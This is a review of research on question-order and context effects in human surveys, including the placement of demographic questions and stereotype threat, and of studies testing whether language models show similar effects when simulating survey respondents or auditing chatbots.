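Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, checked whether the disagreement rate, the share of respondents who trusted only one of the two men, was the same in both question orders of the Clinton and Gore poll. With Clinton first, 4.5% trusted only Clinton and 17.7% trusted only Gore, for a disagreement rate of 22.1%. With Gore first, 19.9% trusted only Gore and 2.6% trusted only Clinton, for a rate of 22.5%. The rates are close, but a sample of this size could only have revealed a difference of about 5.5 percentage points or more.

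Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, extended the test to 72 datasets, 70 from national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each and two from laboratory experiments. According to the news service Inside Science, 66 of the surveys were Pew polls from 2001 to 2011, and the equality held whenever one question immediately followed the other. The laboratory experiments add little evidence. In one, the disagreement rates differed by nearly eight points, but with only 224 people the difference was not significant.

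The equality comes from the mathematics of quantum mechanics, though its proponents don't claim that the brain works by quantum physics. In their model, a person's belief is represented by an arrow, and the two possible answers to a question are directions at right angles to each other. The closer the arrow is to the "yes" direction, the more likely the person is to say yes. Answering turns the arrow to the direction of the answer given, and it starts from there for the next question.

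If there are only two dimensions and the "yes" directions for Clinton and Gore are an angle *θ* apart, any answer about the first politician leaves the arrow at an angle *θ* from the same answer about the second. The chance of giving the opposite answer about the second is then sin²*θ*, regardless of the question order or the person's original beliefs. For the Gallup poll, *θ* would be about 28 degrees.

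This simple version also predicts that people who trust Clinton are as likely to give the opposite answer about Gore as people who distrust Clinton. That prediction failed in the poll, where 8% of those who said they trusted Clinton then said they distrusted Gore, but 38% of those who said they distrusted Clinton then said they trusted Gore. In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) derived requirements of this kind and found that most of the datasets they examined violated them. More complicated versions of the model, in which an answer corresponds to a plane or a larger space, don't have to meet these requirements. They still imply the QQ equality, but researchers have few other ways to test them.

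The Hall of Fame poll violates the equality. Respondents gave different answers about the two players 34% of the time when asked about Rose first and 19% of the time when asked about Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their model doesn't apply to this poll because Gallup explained why each player was ineligible before asking about him, which gave respondents new information between their two answers. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) notes that the data are otherwise similar in structure to the Clinton and Gore data, and questions whether the equality is a test of quantum models at all.

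The equality can't be used to predict the direction of a placement effect. It held for the questions about Clinton and Gore, Gingrich and Dole, and racial hostility, even though the answers moved in different directions each time. It also requires answers to two questions, and a chatbot reads a demographic cue without answering it, so there is no pair of answers to compare.

### Repeating the first answer

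An ordinary mechanism can produce the same equality. Suppose a fraction *r* of people repeat their first answer, whatever it was, and everyone else answers the second question as if it had been asked first. Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that the disagreement rate is then the same in both orders. When a question is asked second, its rating moves towards the other question's rating by *r* times the gap between them.

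In the Gallup poll, the gap was 18 points. Clinton's rise of seven points implies that *r* is 0.39, and Gore's fall of eight implies 0.44. If 40% of people repeated their first answer, Clinton would get 57% when asked about second and Gore would get 61%, almost exactly what Gallup found.

But the calculated share of people who answer differently about the two men is too high. If opinions of the two men were otherwise unrelated and nobody repeated their first answer, that share would be 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.5. If 40% repeated their first answer, the share would fall to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but it is 0.22 in Gallup's data. Matching that would require about 56% to do so, which would have moved each rating by ten points.

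The assumption that opinions of the two men are unrelated is weak, since Democrats probably trusted both more than Republicans did. In an invented example, 80% of one half of the public trust Clinton and 90% trust Gore, while in the other half the figures are 20% and 46%. These average to the 50% and 68% in the poll. If 40% of each half repeat their first answer, trust in the man asked about second is still 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore, and the disagreement rate is now 0.22 in both orders, without any quantum mathematics. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, a reply to Wang and colleagues, develops models of repeated choices in more detail.

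But repetition can't be the general explanation, because it can only bring two ratings closer together. It doesn't explain Gingrich and Dole, whose ratings moved apart, or the pairs in which both ratings rose or both fell. Kang also reports that Wang and colleagues tested a repetition model that satisfied the equality. The model predicted larger order effects where the gap between the two ratings was larger, but in human data the correlation between gap and order effect was only .04. A mechanism that fits one poll to the percentage point may therefore not help predict the results of another.

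### How often effects occur and how far they reach

Famous experiments exaggerate how often order matters, because researchers chose questions that they hoped would show an effect. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, looked for unplanned effects. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, had begun giving random parts of its sample different sets of questions, so many questions followed different material for different respondents. Of 944 comparisons in the 1988 and 1989 surveys, 28 (about 3%) showed a significant difference after adjustment for the sampling design, fewer than the 5% expected by chance alone. After checking whether the differences recurred across years and had a plausible cause, Smith judged that 11 or 12 questions showed real effects.

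Smith estimates that unplanned order effects turn up about once in every 40 to 60 questions. He thinks this estimate is too low, because surveys usually keep closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the ones most likely to affect each other.

Effects are much more common when the questions are related. Tourangeau, Singer and Presser (2003), in *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys*, varied the order of questions about privacy in two surveys. Four of their five experiments produced significant effects in both surveys. But they describe the effects as "generally local". Question order did not affect answers to attitude questions later in the questionnaire, or the relationship between people's attitudes and their background characteristics. For most households, the researchers could also check whether the household had returned its census form, and question order had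 no consistent influence on how well attitudes matched that behaviour.

Other evidence on the distance between questions is mixed. In several experiments, the order effect survived with little or no loss when unrelated questions separated the two related ones. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues later combined experiments of this type and found that intervening questions do weaken effects. Smith suspects that the more durable effects were unusually strong. He also found cases in which the effect seemed limited to the first related question that followed. In one case, questions about grievances lowered confidence in the first of 13 institutions on a list but had no significant influence on ratings of the other 12.

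On balance, these results support the accessibility prediction about growing conversations. They also suggest that the effect of a cue in a system prompt may fade faster once the user has asked something related to it, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how fast.

### Predicting from theory and from precedent

Schuman and Presser concluded in 1981 that order effects are "not pervasive" but "can be very large" and are "difficult to predict". About a decade later, Smith still called question order probably the least developed and most problematic part of survey research. Researchers had run nearly 100 experiments by then, but he thought they had treated several different phenomena as one and had rarely tested competing explanations against each other.

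Later evidence softens that verdict but does not overturn it. Researchers can now say that related questions placed close together will often affect each other and that unrelated ones rarely will. Where a norm of fairness applies, they can predict which populations should show an effect. In national surveys that ask two questions back to back, they can expect the disagreement rate to be the same in either order.

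Survey researchers, however, predict the direction of an order effect most reliably when they have asked the same questions before. In 13 of 14 samples, asking about birth defects first lowered support for the other kind of abortion, as it had in 1979. A pollster could have predicted this direction from the 1979 result alone, even though the two leading explanations for the effect failed in Scandinavia. An auditor who wants to know what happens when a user's religion moves into a system prompt can't use the abortion result in the same way, and would have to rely on theory or find a closer precedent.

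## Experiments on asking people their demographics first or last

Researchers have tested the placement of demographic questions by asking some people for their age, sex and ethnicity at the start of an exam or questionnaire and others at the end, or by leaving the questions out. These experiments are a closer precedent for moving a demographic cue in a prompt than those on abortion or Communist reporters, because the earlier questions ask about the respondent's own group membership.

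### A question about ethnicity before a test

The position of demographic questions became controversial because of stereotype threat, the theory that people do worse on a test when they worry about confirming a negative stereotype about their group. In 1995, the psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and White undergraduates difficult verbal questions from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. In the fourth of their studies, some students were asked their ethnicity just before the test. *The Challenge of Stereotype Threat for the Testing Community* (Stricker, 2008) reports that Black students who were asked scored lower than Black students who were not, while the question made no difference to White students' scores.

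Steele and Aronson presented the questions as a problem-solving task, as Stricker (1998) notes in *Inquiring About Examinees' Ethnicity and Sex*, so stating one's ethnicity was apparently enough to bring the stereotype to mind. They also adjusted the scores for students' earlier results on the SAT, a college admissions test, so the comparison is between students with similar SAT scores. It doesn't measure how much of the usual gap between Black and White test takers such a question could explain.

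Many real exams collect the same information just before students start. Stricker and Ward (2004), in *Stereotype threat, inquiring about test takers' ethnicity and gender, and standardized test performance*, examined whether this harms performance. Their first experiment used the AP Calculus AB exam, which can earn American high-school students college credit. In 77 classes, 897 students filled in the standard answer sheet, which included questions about ethnicity and gender, while 755 students in another 77 classes received a sheet with those sections masked. Grades did not differ significantly between the two conditions for any ethnic group or either sex.

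The second experiment used placement tests at a community college, where 709 students answered the demographic questions and 632 did not. The only significant difference on the four tests was in elementary algebra, where men who had not answered the questions did worse than men who had.

### A dispute over small effects

Stricker and Ward counted an effect only if it was statistically significant, survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and was large enough to matter in practice. One of their measures of size was eta (*η*), whose square is the share of the variation in scores that an effect accounts for. They required *η* to exceed .10, which means the effect had to account for more than 1% of the variation.

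Danaher and Crandall (2008), in *Stereotype threat in applied settings re-examined*, lowered that requirement to .05, or 0.25% of the variation, and dropped the strict correction. They argued that even a small effect matters when a test influences so many people's education and careers. By their criteria, the timing of the questions did affect calculus results. Women did better and men did worse when asked their gender after the test instead of before, which narrowed the gap between them by 33%.

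Narrowing a gap by a third may still be a small effect if the gap is small, and part of the narrowing came from men doing worse. The placement tests are harder to interpret. Danaher and Crandall found that women did substantially better and men slightly worse when the demographic questions didn't come first, whereas Stricker reports a significant difference only for men. Stricker also describes the comparison as removing the demographic questions, while Danaher and Crandall describe it as moving them to the end.

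Stricker and Ward (2008) replied in *Stereotype Threat in Applied Settings Re-Examined* that they doubted moving the questions would be an effective remedy everywhere. But both sides analysed data from the same students, and changing the threshold for what counts as an effect can't show whether the effect would appear again in another sample.

*Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* describes a 2019 test of stereotype threat with 1,169 British pupils taking a national mathematics competition. The researchers preregistered their analysis and gave pupils answer sheets that asked for gender either before or after the test. Girls who stated their gender first scored 47.3 out of 135 on average, and girls who stated it last scored 45.0. The difference was not significant and went in the opposite direction from the one stereotype threat predicts. A 95% confidence interval calculated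 from the reported test statistic runs from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about five points from asking girls their gender first.

The British study had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between gender and timing that explained 0.65% of the variation, so it could easily have missed one that only just met Danaher and Crandall's threshold of 0.25%. The competition also had lower stakes than AP Calculus, and stereotypes about girls and mathematics may have weakened since the original experiment in the 1990s. The original data gave some suggestion that early questions harmed Black girls more than White girls, but the British researchers couldn't check this because they had not recorded ethnicity. Still, their study was a preregistered test with new pupils, which is better evidence than a second analysis of old data, and it found no sign of harm.

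*Stereotype Threat?* (Maries and Singh, 2016) made the same comparison in physics and found that asking students to state their gender immediately before a standardised test of physics concepts did not lower their scores. Men's and women's scores differed whether or not they had answered the gender question. A much larger randomised trial, with about 12,000 students, could help settle the matter, but the conference abstract by Nissen, Van Dusen and Roberge, *Stereotype threat on low-stakes formative physics assessments*, describes the design but reports no results.

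Stricker suggests that most later researchers did not find Steele and Aronson's effect because students taking a real exam are motivated enough to overcome any threat. Steele and two colleagues suggested instead that real exams already make students so conscious of the stereotype that a demographic question adds nothing. Stricker calls this speculation. In a survey of people who had just taken the GMAT, a business-school admissions test, fewer than 20% of any group said that others underestimated their ability, and the figures for minority and White test takers were similar. The original effect may also have been a chance result or too small to detect reliably.

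### Drop-out, missing answers and opinions

Survey designers have had other reasons to leave demographic questions until last. Respondents may find them dull or intrusive and give up. Researchers have therefore measured drop-out and missing answers more often than changes in opinion.

Teclaw, Price and Osatuke measured both missing answers and opinions in a staff survey for the US Veterans Health Administration. NeoAcademic's *Where to Place Demographics on Your Surveys* describes the experiment, in which 4,508 respondents answered demographic questions either first or last. On one of the three questionnaires, respondents answered about 97% of the demographic questions when they came first and about 87% when they came last. Average scores on the leadership, conflict resolution and workplace culture scales did not change.

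With roughly 1,500 people per scale, half in each order, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. That rules out a large change in the average, but not a small one or opposite changes among women and men that would cancel out.

Schneider and Harknett (2025), in *Don't Save the Demographics for Last*, placed questions about age, gender and ethnicity at the beginning, in the middle or near the end of an online survey of 1,475 employees of Starbucks, Rite Aid and Lowe's. Nearly half of the respondents had left by question 18 of a possible 126, but the position of the demographic questions had no effect on when people quit. The share of people who supplied the information was about 60 percentage points higher when the questions came first than when they came near the end. The experiment did not test whether early placement changed what workers said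 about their jobs.

People who answered the early demographic questions were also about four years younger, on average, than people who answered the late ones, most likely because younger workers left the survey sooner and fewer of them reached the late questions. This could produce a false context effect. If younger workers were less satisfied with their pay, for example, a researcher who analysed only people of known age would find lower satisfaction in the version with early demographic questions, even if question order had not changed anyone's answers. A fair comparison would have to include everyone who reached the pay question, whether or not they gave their age.

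There is less evidence on whether the position of demographic questions affects the accuracy of the answers to them. Schneider and Harknett cite one mailed survey in which people reported their ethnicity either at the end of the questionnaire or on a separate sheet. The answers matched administrative records about equally well in both versions.

### Before or after an experimental treatment

Political scientists face a similar choice when they test whether a message affects some groups more than others. They can measure the characteristic that defines the groups, called a moderator, before or after people see the message. Asking first may change how people react to the message (priming bias), but if researchers ask afterwards, the message may change how people answer (post-treatment bias). Klar, Leeper and Robison (2019), in *Studying Identities with Experiments*, argue that researchers who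 study identity are often right to ask afterwards, especially when their subjects identify as women or minorities.

Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, worked out how badly each bias could mislead researchers. One of their examples is an experiment in Kenya, where people heard a campaign speech that either did or did not mention land rights. The researchers expected the land appeal to work better on people who felt insecure about their own land. Call its effect on support for the candidate *τ*(1) among insecure people and *τ*(0) among everyone else. The quantity they wanted was

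*δ* = *τ*(1) − *τ*(0)

Each effect is a change in the proportion supporting the candidate, so it must lie between −1 and 1, and *δ* must lie between −2 and 2. Blackwell and colleagues prove that asking about land first doesn't narrow this range unless researchers make further assumptions, because researchers can't observe how people who answered that question first would have reacted to the speech without it.

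The simple estimates from 375 respondents put *δ* between 0.25 and 0.50. If the early question could shift support in only one direction, the estimated range for *δ* stays above zero as long as the question changed the responses of fewer than about 20% of people. When the land question came after the speech, the estimated range stayed above zero only if the change in timing changed fewer than about 7% of people's answers about land. Both thresholds ignore sampling error, which was large enough to make even the sign of *δ* uncertain.

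A speech can change how secure people feel about their land but is unlikely to change their age or ethnicity. For such fixed traits, the main concern is priming, which researchers can avoid by asking afterwards or by using existing data. Blackwell and colleagues recommend voter files, census data or an earlier survey when available.

Experiments that look for priming bias usually find little, although it could be large in theory. Sheagley and Clifford (2025) compared moderators measured immediately before a treatment with moderators measured in an earlier survey. Blackwell and colleagues report that the estimated treatment effects were similar, as were the differences in those effects between groups, though Sheagley and Clifford warned against generalising to every kind of political experiment. In *Where to place sensitive questions?*, d’Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz (2025) point out, however,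 that timing did matter for racial resentment, a set of questions that measures prejudice against Black Americans.

d’Urso and colleagues then examined five experiments that varied the position of questions about racism, sexism or resentment of Muslim Americans. Placing these questions before the treatment instead of after it did not significantly change the average outcome in any of them. In one experiment, 590 White Americans repeatedly chose which of two immigrants should receive a green card. Middle Eastern applicants won 46.4% of their match-ups when the questions about Muslims came first, which was significantly below half. When those questions came afterwards, the figure was 48.4%, which was not. A researcher could report discrimination in one version and none in the other, even though the results differed by only two points and the difference between them was not significant.

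Larger differences appeared when the researchers divided respondents by their level of prejudice. Among people with high resentment of Muslims, Muslim applicants did about 11 points better when the resentment questions came after the choices than when they came before. In another experiment, White Americans read a description of Black Lives Matter that emphasised either Black women or Black unity. Emphasising women produced more support among people low in racial resentment only when the resentment questions came last, and among people high in resentment only when the questions came first. The researchers made many of these three-way comparisons and had not preregistered them, so some differences probably arose by chance. The resentment questions also measured opinions of other groups, which is different from asking people to state their own group.

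Only some of these experiments varied the position of demographic questions and measured scores or opinions. Asking the questions first clearly lowered Black students' test scores in Steele and Aronson's laboratory. Its effect on the calculus and placement tests depends on how the data are analyzed, and researchers found no significant effect on British mathematics scores, American physics scores or the three Veterans Health Administration scales. Outside the laboratory, asking about demographics first seldom changes average answers, and when it does, the change is probably less than about 0.15 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because few researchers have looked for opinion changes within demographic groups.

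### Being asked and being told

Asking survey respondents their religion can make it more salient to them, but they already know what it is. A chatbot that reads "The user is a Christian" usually gains information it didn't have.

Asking people about a demographic trait can make it more salient, but it can also hint at what the researcher cares about. The letterhead of a research institute, for example, influenced how people explained mass murders. Similarly, a student who has to state her gender before a mathematics test may conclude that the examiners expect gender to matter, although she learns nothing about her own gender from the question.

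Many stereotype threat experiments also did more than ask people their demographics. In another of their studies, Steele and Aronson told some students that the test measured intellectual ability. Steven Spencer and colleagues told some participants that men and women did equally well on their test. These statements gave people new information about the test. Stricker cites an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations across 43 studies, but that average includes studies like these, so it is a poor guide to what a demographic question can do.

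To separate information from salience, take a user who asks a chatbot for a reading for a parent's funeral. Suppose that the chatbot would suggest a Bible passage to 80% of users it knew to be Christian and 10% of users it knew not to be. Suppose also that it behaves as if it averaged over the users who might be asking. If *p* is the probability it gives to this user being Christian, the share of replies with a Bible passage is

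0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

Telling the chatbot that the user is Christian raises *p* to 1 and the share to 80%. The size of the change depends on what the chatbot could already infer.

| What the chatbot has to go on | *p* before the cue | Bible passage before the cue | Increase from information alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 30% | 31% | 49 points |
| The user has mentioned a parish priest | 90% | 73% | 7 points |
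| The user has already said "I am a Christian" | 100% | 80% | None |

The numbers are invented, but they show why results from people can't predict how much a first mention will change a chatbot's replies. A survey respondent is always in the situation shown in the last row. In the first row, the chatbot's replies change by 49 points, even though religion is no more salient to it than to any other system that had just learned the same fact.

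The last row also suggests an experiment in which researchers tell the chatbot the user's religion early in the conversation and, in half of the runs, mention it again just before the request. If the share of Bible passages were 80% without the repetition and 84% with it, new information about the user's religion couldn't explain the difference. Salience could, although the chatbot might also treat the repetition as a hint that the user wants a religious reading. Information should have the smallest effect when the chatbot could already have inferred the user's religion, while salience could have an effect even when that inference was certain.

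The usual comparison between asking demographic questions first and asking them last doesn't match a placement effect. When the questions come last, respondents have already given their other answers, so that condition corresponds to a chatbot with no demographic cue. A cue in the system prompt and a cue in the user turn both come before the chatbot's reply. Sheagley and Clifford's comparison is a closer match, because people in both conditions had already answered the questions, either just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. It mostly found little difference, which would suggest a small placement effect if distance were all that changed, but moving a cue between the system prompt and the user turn also changes its source.

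Subtracting the result for one placement from the result for the other removes most of the effect of new information, because both placements give the chatbot the same fact. It removes the whole effect only if the chatbot treats both sources as equally reliable. Suppose the chatbot assigns a 100% probability to the user being Christian when the system prompt states it, but 95% when the user does. The shares of Bible passages would be 80% and 76.5%, a placement effect of 3.5 points even with no difference in salience. Experiments on asking people about themselves can't predict this part of the effect, since respondents don't normally doubt their own religion.

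## Do language models show survey context effects?

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents usually ask questions in separate sessions, which prevents question-order effects because the model can't see its earlier answers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reviewed 75 preprints that ran such simulations and found that 66 used separate sessions, many of them deliberately, to stop one answer from influencing the next. Most experiments that test survey manipulations on models have instead studied response-order effects, which require only one question.

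### Reordering the answer options

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a US government questionnaire on topics such as schooling, work and health insurance. It measured the probability each model assigned to each option's letter. Every model favoured the option labelled A, and small models did so most strongly. The order of the two options in a question about sex could make GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

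When the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately, preferences for a letter were more common than preferences for a position in the list. When they replaced the letter B with I, small models began to favour I, probably because so many English sentences start with it. Theories of accessibility and conversational norms give no reason to expect this.

A year later, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues compared models with people more directly. They changed questions in five ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options, adding a "don't know" option or asking whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". As a control, they also added typos, which don't change people's answers. They sampled 50 answers to each version of each question from nine models, including several versions of Meta's Llama 2 and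 two versions of GPT-3.5.

No model reproduced the human pattern for all five changes, and typos significantly altered every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest, but typos still affected its answers to the questions used for three of the five changes. The chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, were less sensitive than the base versions to changes that affect people and more sensitive to typos. Without the typo control, some models' answers would have seemed much more like people's than they were.

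Later studies found a more consistent pattern, in which models favour the last answer option. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. All nine favoured the last option. Llama-3.1-8B was more than 20 times as likely to choose an option when that option was listed last instead of first. A later version of the study covered 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews, and Kang reports that it found this recency bias in almost all the models.

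In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the answer options lowered the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from about 0.47 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of about 0.20. Telling the model to answer as a member of each of ten demographic groups made little difference to the shift, which ranged from 0.17 for conservatives to 0.23 for older people. The researchers concluded that the effect probably came from the underlying model and had little to do with the persona.

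It is unclear whether a recency bias counts as human-like, because people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late options when they hear one. Tjuatja and colleagues used written surveys as their comparison and so expected a preference for early options. Rupprecht and colleagues initially expected the same, but they note that the bias they found resembles the one in oral surveys. Either comparison is defensible, since a prompt is written text but a model processes it in sequence. Because researchers could have described a preference for either end of the list as human-like, the match with oral surveys is weak evidence unless they choose the comparison beforehand.

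None of these experiments tested whether an earlier question changes the answer to a later one.

### Swapping two questions

Kang's audit from July 2026 did test that. It used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Kang needed the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which are easy to get from an open model.

Kang first puts question *A* in a user turn, with an instruction to reply with one letter. Kang records the probability of each letter and then makes two copies of the conversation, one for each possible answer. The model's turn contains the letter for "yes" in the first copy and the letter for "no" in the second. Question *B* follows in a new user turn in both copies, and Kang records the probabilities again. Kang then repeats the procedure with *B* first.

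Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of each combination of answers. If the model answers yes to *A* with probability 0.9 and, after a yes, answers no to *B* with probability 0.2, the probability of that combination is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This method covers rare combinations that sampling might miss. It also keeps the first answer in the conversation as the model's own response, which putting both questions in one message would not do.

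Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from classic surveys, including the one about Clinton and Gore, and three repeated classic pairs with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the original results. The other five were new, and one of them asked whether each of two job candidates should get an interview. The new pairs used "Yes" and "No" as answers. Kang ran the other 13 pairs twice, swapping answers A and B, and averaged the results.

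The model violated the QQ equality on 13 of the 18 pairs, meaning that its disagreement rates in the two orders differed by more than 0.02, the margin Kang set in advance. The equality usually holds in national surveys of people.

The model was so certain of its answers that this apparently clear difference between it and people is hard to interpret. Kang counts a pair as saturated if one answer has a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. If a model were completely certain of every answer, its disagreement rate in each order would be either 0 or 1. The two rates would then be identical or differ by 1, and a margin of 0.02 would be meaningless.

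A saturated model can also satisfy the equality for uninteresting reasons. For one pair of questions, the model answered yes to both with a probability of 39% and no to both with a probability of 61% in one order, but always answered no to both in the other. Its two answers never differed from each other in either order, so the equality held even though changing the order shifted the probability of a yes to each question by 39 percentage points.

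Swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used them. For Blair and Brown, changing the question order moved the two ratings by a combined 156 points under one assignment of letters and by less than five under the other, so someone who tested only one assignment could have found either a very large effect or almost none.

Kang checked for simpler explanations. The two permitted answers together received nearly all the probability, so excluding other words did not exaggerate the model's certainty. Samples of 200 conversations on selected pairs agreed with the calculated probabilities. Asking the model to answer as an average American survey respondent from a particular year changed many of its answers but did not make them less certain. Seven of the eight pairs tested this way were saturated.

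The audit also tested whether the change in disagreement was too large to result from an earlier question influencing a later one. Such influence is sufficient if the two disagreement rates differ by no more than the total distance that the two "yes" percentages move when the order changes. No pair clearly exceeded that limit, though two were too close to it to tell. Influence between questions could therefore explain the violations, but the test doesn't show which ordinary explanation is correct.

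### Why saturation spoils the comparison with people

Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no, are a convenient measure of how strongly an earlier question shifts an answer. Clinton's rise from 50% to 57% in the Gallup poll is an increase of 0.28 in log-odds. The same increase would take a model that already gave yes a probability of 99.9% to 99.92%, an unnoticeable change. A shift large enough to reverse the answer would move the probability by nearly 100 points. In percentage points, a model with probabilities this close to 0 or 100% therefore seems to show either no effect or a very large one.

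Individual people are often just as definite. Each respondent in Gallup's poll gave one answer, so the 57% figure for Clinton's honesty reflects differences between respondents rather than how sure each one was. A saturated model resembles one respondent more than a sample, so repeating a question that it answers with 99.9% certainty would only show the same respondent's answer again.

One possible remedy is to give the model many personas and count how many change their answers. Kang suggests that such a mixture could stand in for the variety of a human population, but this works only if the personas disagree, and often they don't. Lam and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the demographic profiles of 2,012 Singaporeans, with 14 characteristics each, and ran every profile 30 times. On eight of the 27 questions, all 60,360 answers were identical. For example, every simulated respondent said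 that a man beating his wife was never justifiable. Across all questions, the standard deviation of the model's answers was about a quarter of that of the human answers.

Certainty still varied a good deal between questions. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, which divides Singaporeans, the simulated answers kept about two-thirds of the human spread. Williams and colleagues also found less uniformity in Phi-3-mini, which gave the same answer in all 500 samples on only 6 to 17 of 193 questions, depending on the persona. They used a different criterion from Kang's and a sampling setting that allows some randomness, but their result is a reason not to assume that every model is saturated on every topic.

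Averaging can also produce a meaningless spread of answers. If a model always chooses A, whatever A stands for, averaging over both assignments of letters gives 50% yes and 50% no. This looks like a divided public, even though the model's choice was certain each time and didn't depend on the question. This may partly explain why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found nearly random answers from base models after averaging over every order of the options.

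### Earlier answers in larger models

Measuring changes in log-odds avoids part of the problem, because it can detect effects too weak to change the answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) used this method on 22 open models of up to about 73 billion parameters. The questions came in pairs about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong placed either "Yes" or "No" in the model's first turn and measured how this changed the log-odds of its second answer. The two conversations differed only in that word. Survey researchers can't isolate the effect of an earlier answer this way, because people who answer differently also differ in other ways.

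The first answer influenced the second in all four families of models, but a "yes" sometimes made another "yes" more likely and sometimes less likely. Armstrong also took the difference between a model's internal state after saying yes and after saying no, and added it to the model's processing. In three base models, this pushed the second answer the opposite way on at most 21% of questions. In the versions trained to follow instructions, the figure was between 14% and 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 it was 96%, and changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that carried the influence. Kang tested this same model, so Kang's findings may not be typical even of small models.

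The effects did follow a pattern within each model. Armstrong could predict the direction and strength of the influence from measurements of how a model represented its answer to each question separately, for subjects that had not been used to choose the method's settings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 and were generally higher in larger models. An auditor with access to the model's internals could use this kind of prediction, but it doesn't draw on human survey results.

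Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, reversed the order of questions for eight open models, with human answers for comparison. In the original experiment, 843 Americans rated, in random order, their support for affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile away. When the housing was closer, support fell 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters on a four-point scale.

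Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this figure, with −0.242. But reversing the order of the two sets of questions changed the model's result by 0.367, more than the difference it was supposed to reproduce. Since each order made up half of the planned sessions, the result must have been roughly −0.06 in one order and −0.43 in the other. Among people, reversing the order changed the result by only about 0.04, which was not significant. Cai and colleagues didn't directly test whether the model's order effect differed from the human one. A researcher who used only one order with the model would have concluded either that owners and renters hardly differed or that they differed much more than they really do.

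Personality tests provide further evidence that earlier items affect later answers. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models personality tests while keeping previous questions and answers in the conversation. According to Kang, they found that some models were more sensitive to question order than others. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha (2024) varied how many questions models received from a 100-item personality questionnaire and found that their answers shifted towards socially desirable ones. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

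Salecha's result probably resembles the experiment with a research institute's letterhead more than an ordinary question-order effect. A long series of questions about character looks like a personality test in a way that a single question about being talkative does not. The extra questions may therefore have given the models evidence of the questionnaire's purpose, and so of what kind of answer would look good.

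### One question at a time or the whole questionnaire

If earlier questions affect a model's answers, the model should answer differently when given an entire questionnaire at once than when asked about each topic in a fresh session. Lam and colleagues compared these two methods with GPT-5.4, using the same Singaporean profiles and 27 questions about immigration and ethics.

Some averages changed considerably. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement that immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees averaged 1.76 in separate sessions and 1.30 in the full questionnaire, a difference of more than half the standard deviation of the human answers. The average among real Singaporeans was 0.52. Acceptance of homosexuality fell from 5.05 to 4.20 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.38 among people. Other averages hardly changed, and on eight questions all simulated respondents gave the same answer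 within each method.

These differences can't be attributed to question order alone. The full questionnaire was a longer prompt that asked for many answers at once, and the order of the questions never changed. Both methods kept related questions together, with all eight immigration statements in one block. Question-order effects in people occur mainly between related questions that are close to each other, so the comparison didn't vary the context most likely to produce them.

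Lam and colleagues concluded that the faster method, which puts everything in one prompt, was at least as accurate overall. Its average error was 0.37 human standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for separate sessions. But two methods can have the same average error and still give different answers to the same question.

Showing models their earlier answers doesn't make their responses resemble a population's either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in the American Community Survey questionnaire in order, with a summary of their previous answers in each prompt. They generated 100,000 completed questionnaires from most models and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from real census records. The classifier was more than 90% accurate for every model.

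### How well human results predict the models' behaviour

Models do show question-order effects, but this first level of prediction is the only one of the four that holds. Even this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because typos changed the models' answers too. Survey research also predicts that unrelated questions will rarely affect each other. Kang, Armstrong, and Cai and colleagues all used closely related questions, so their experiments can't show whether this is true of models.

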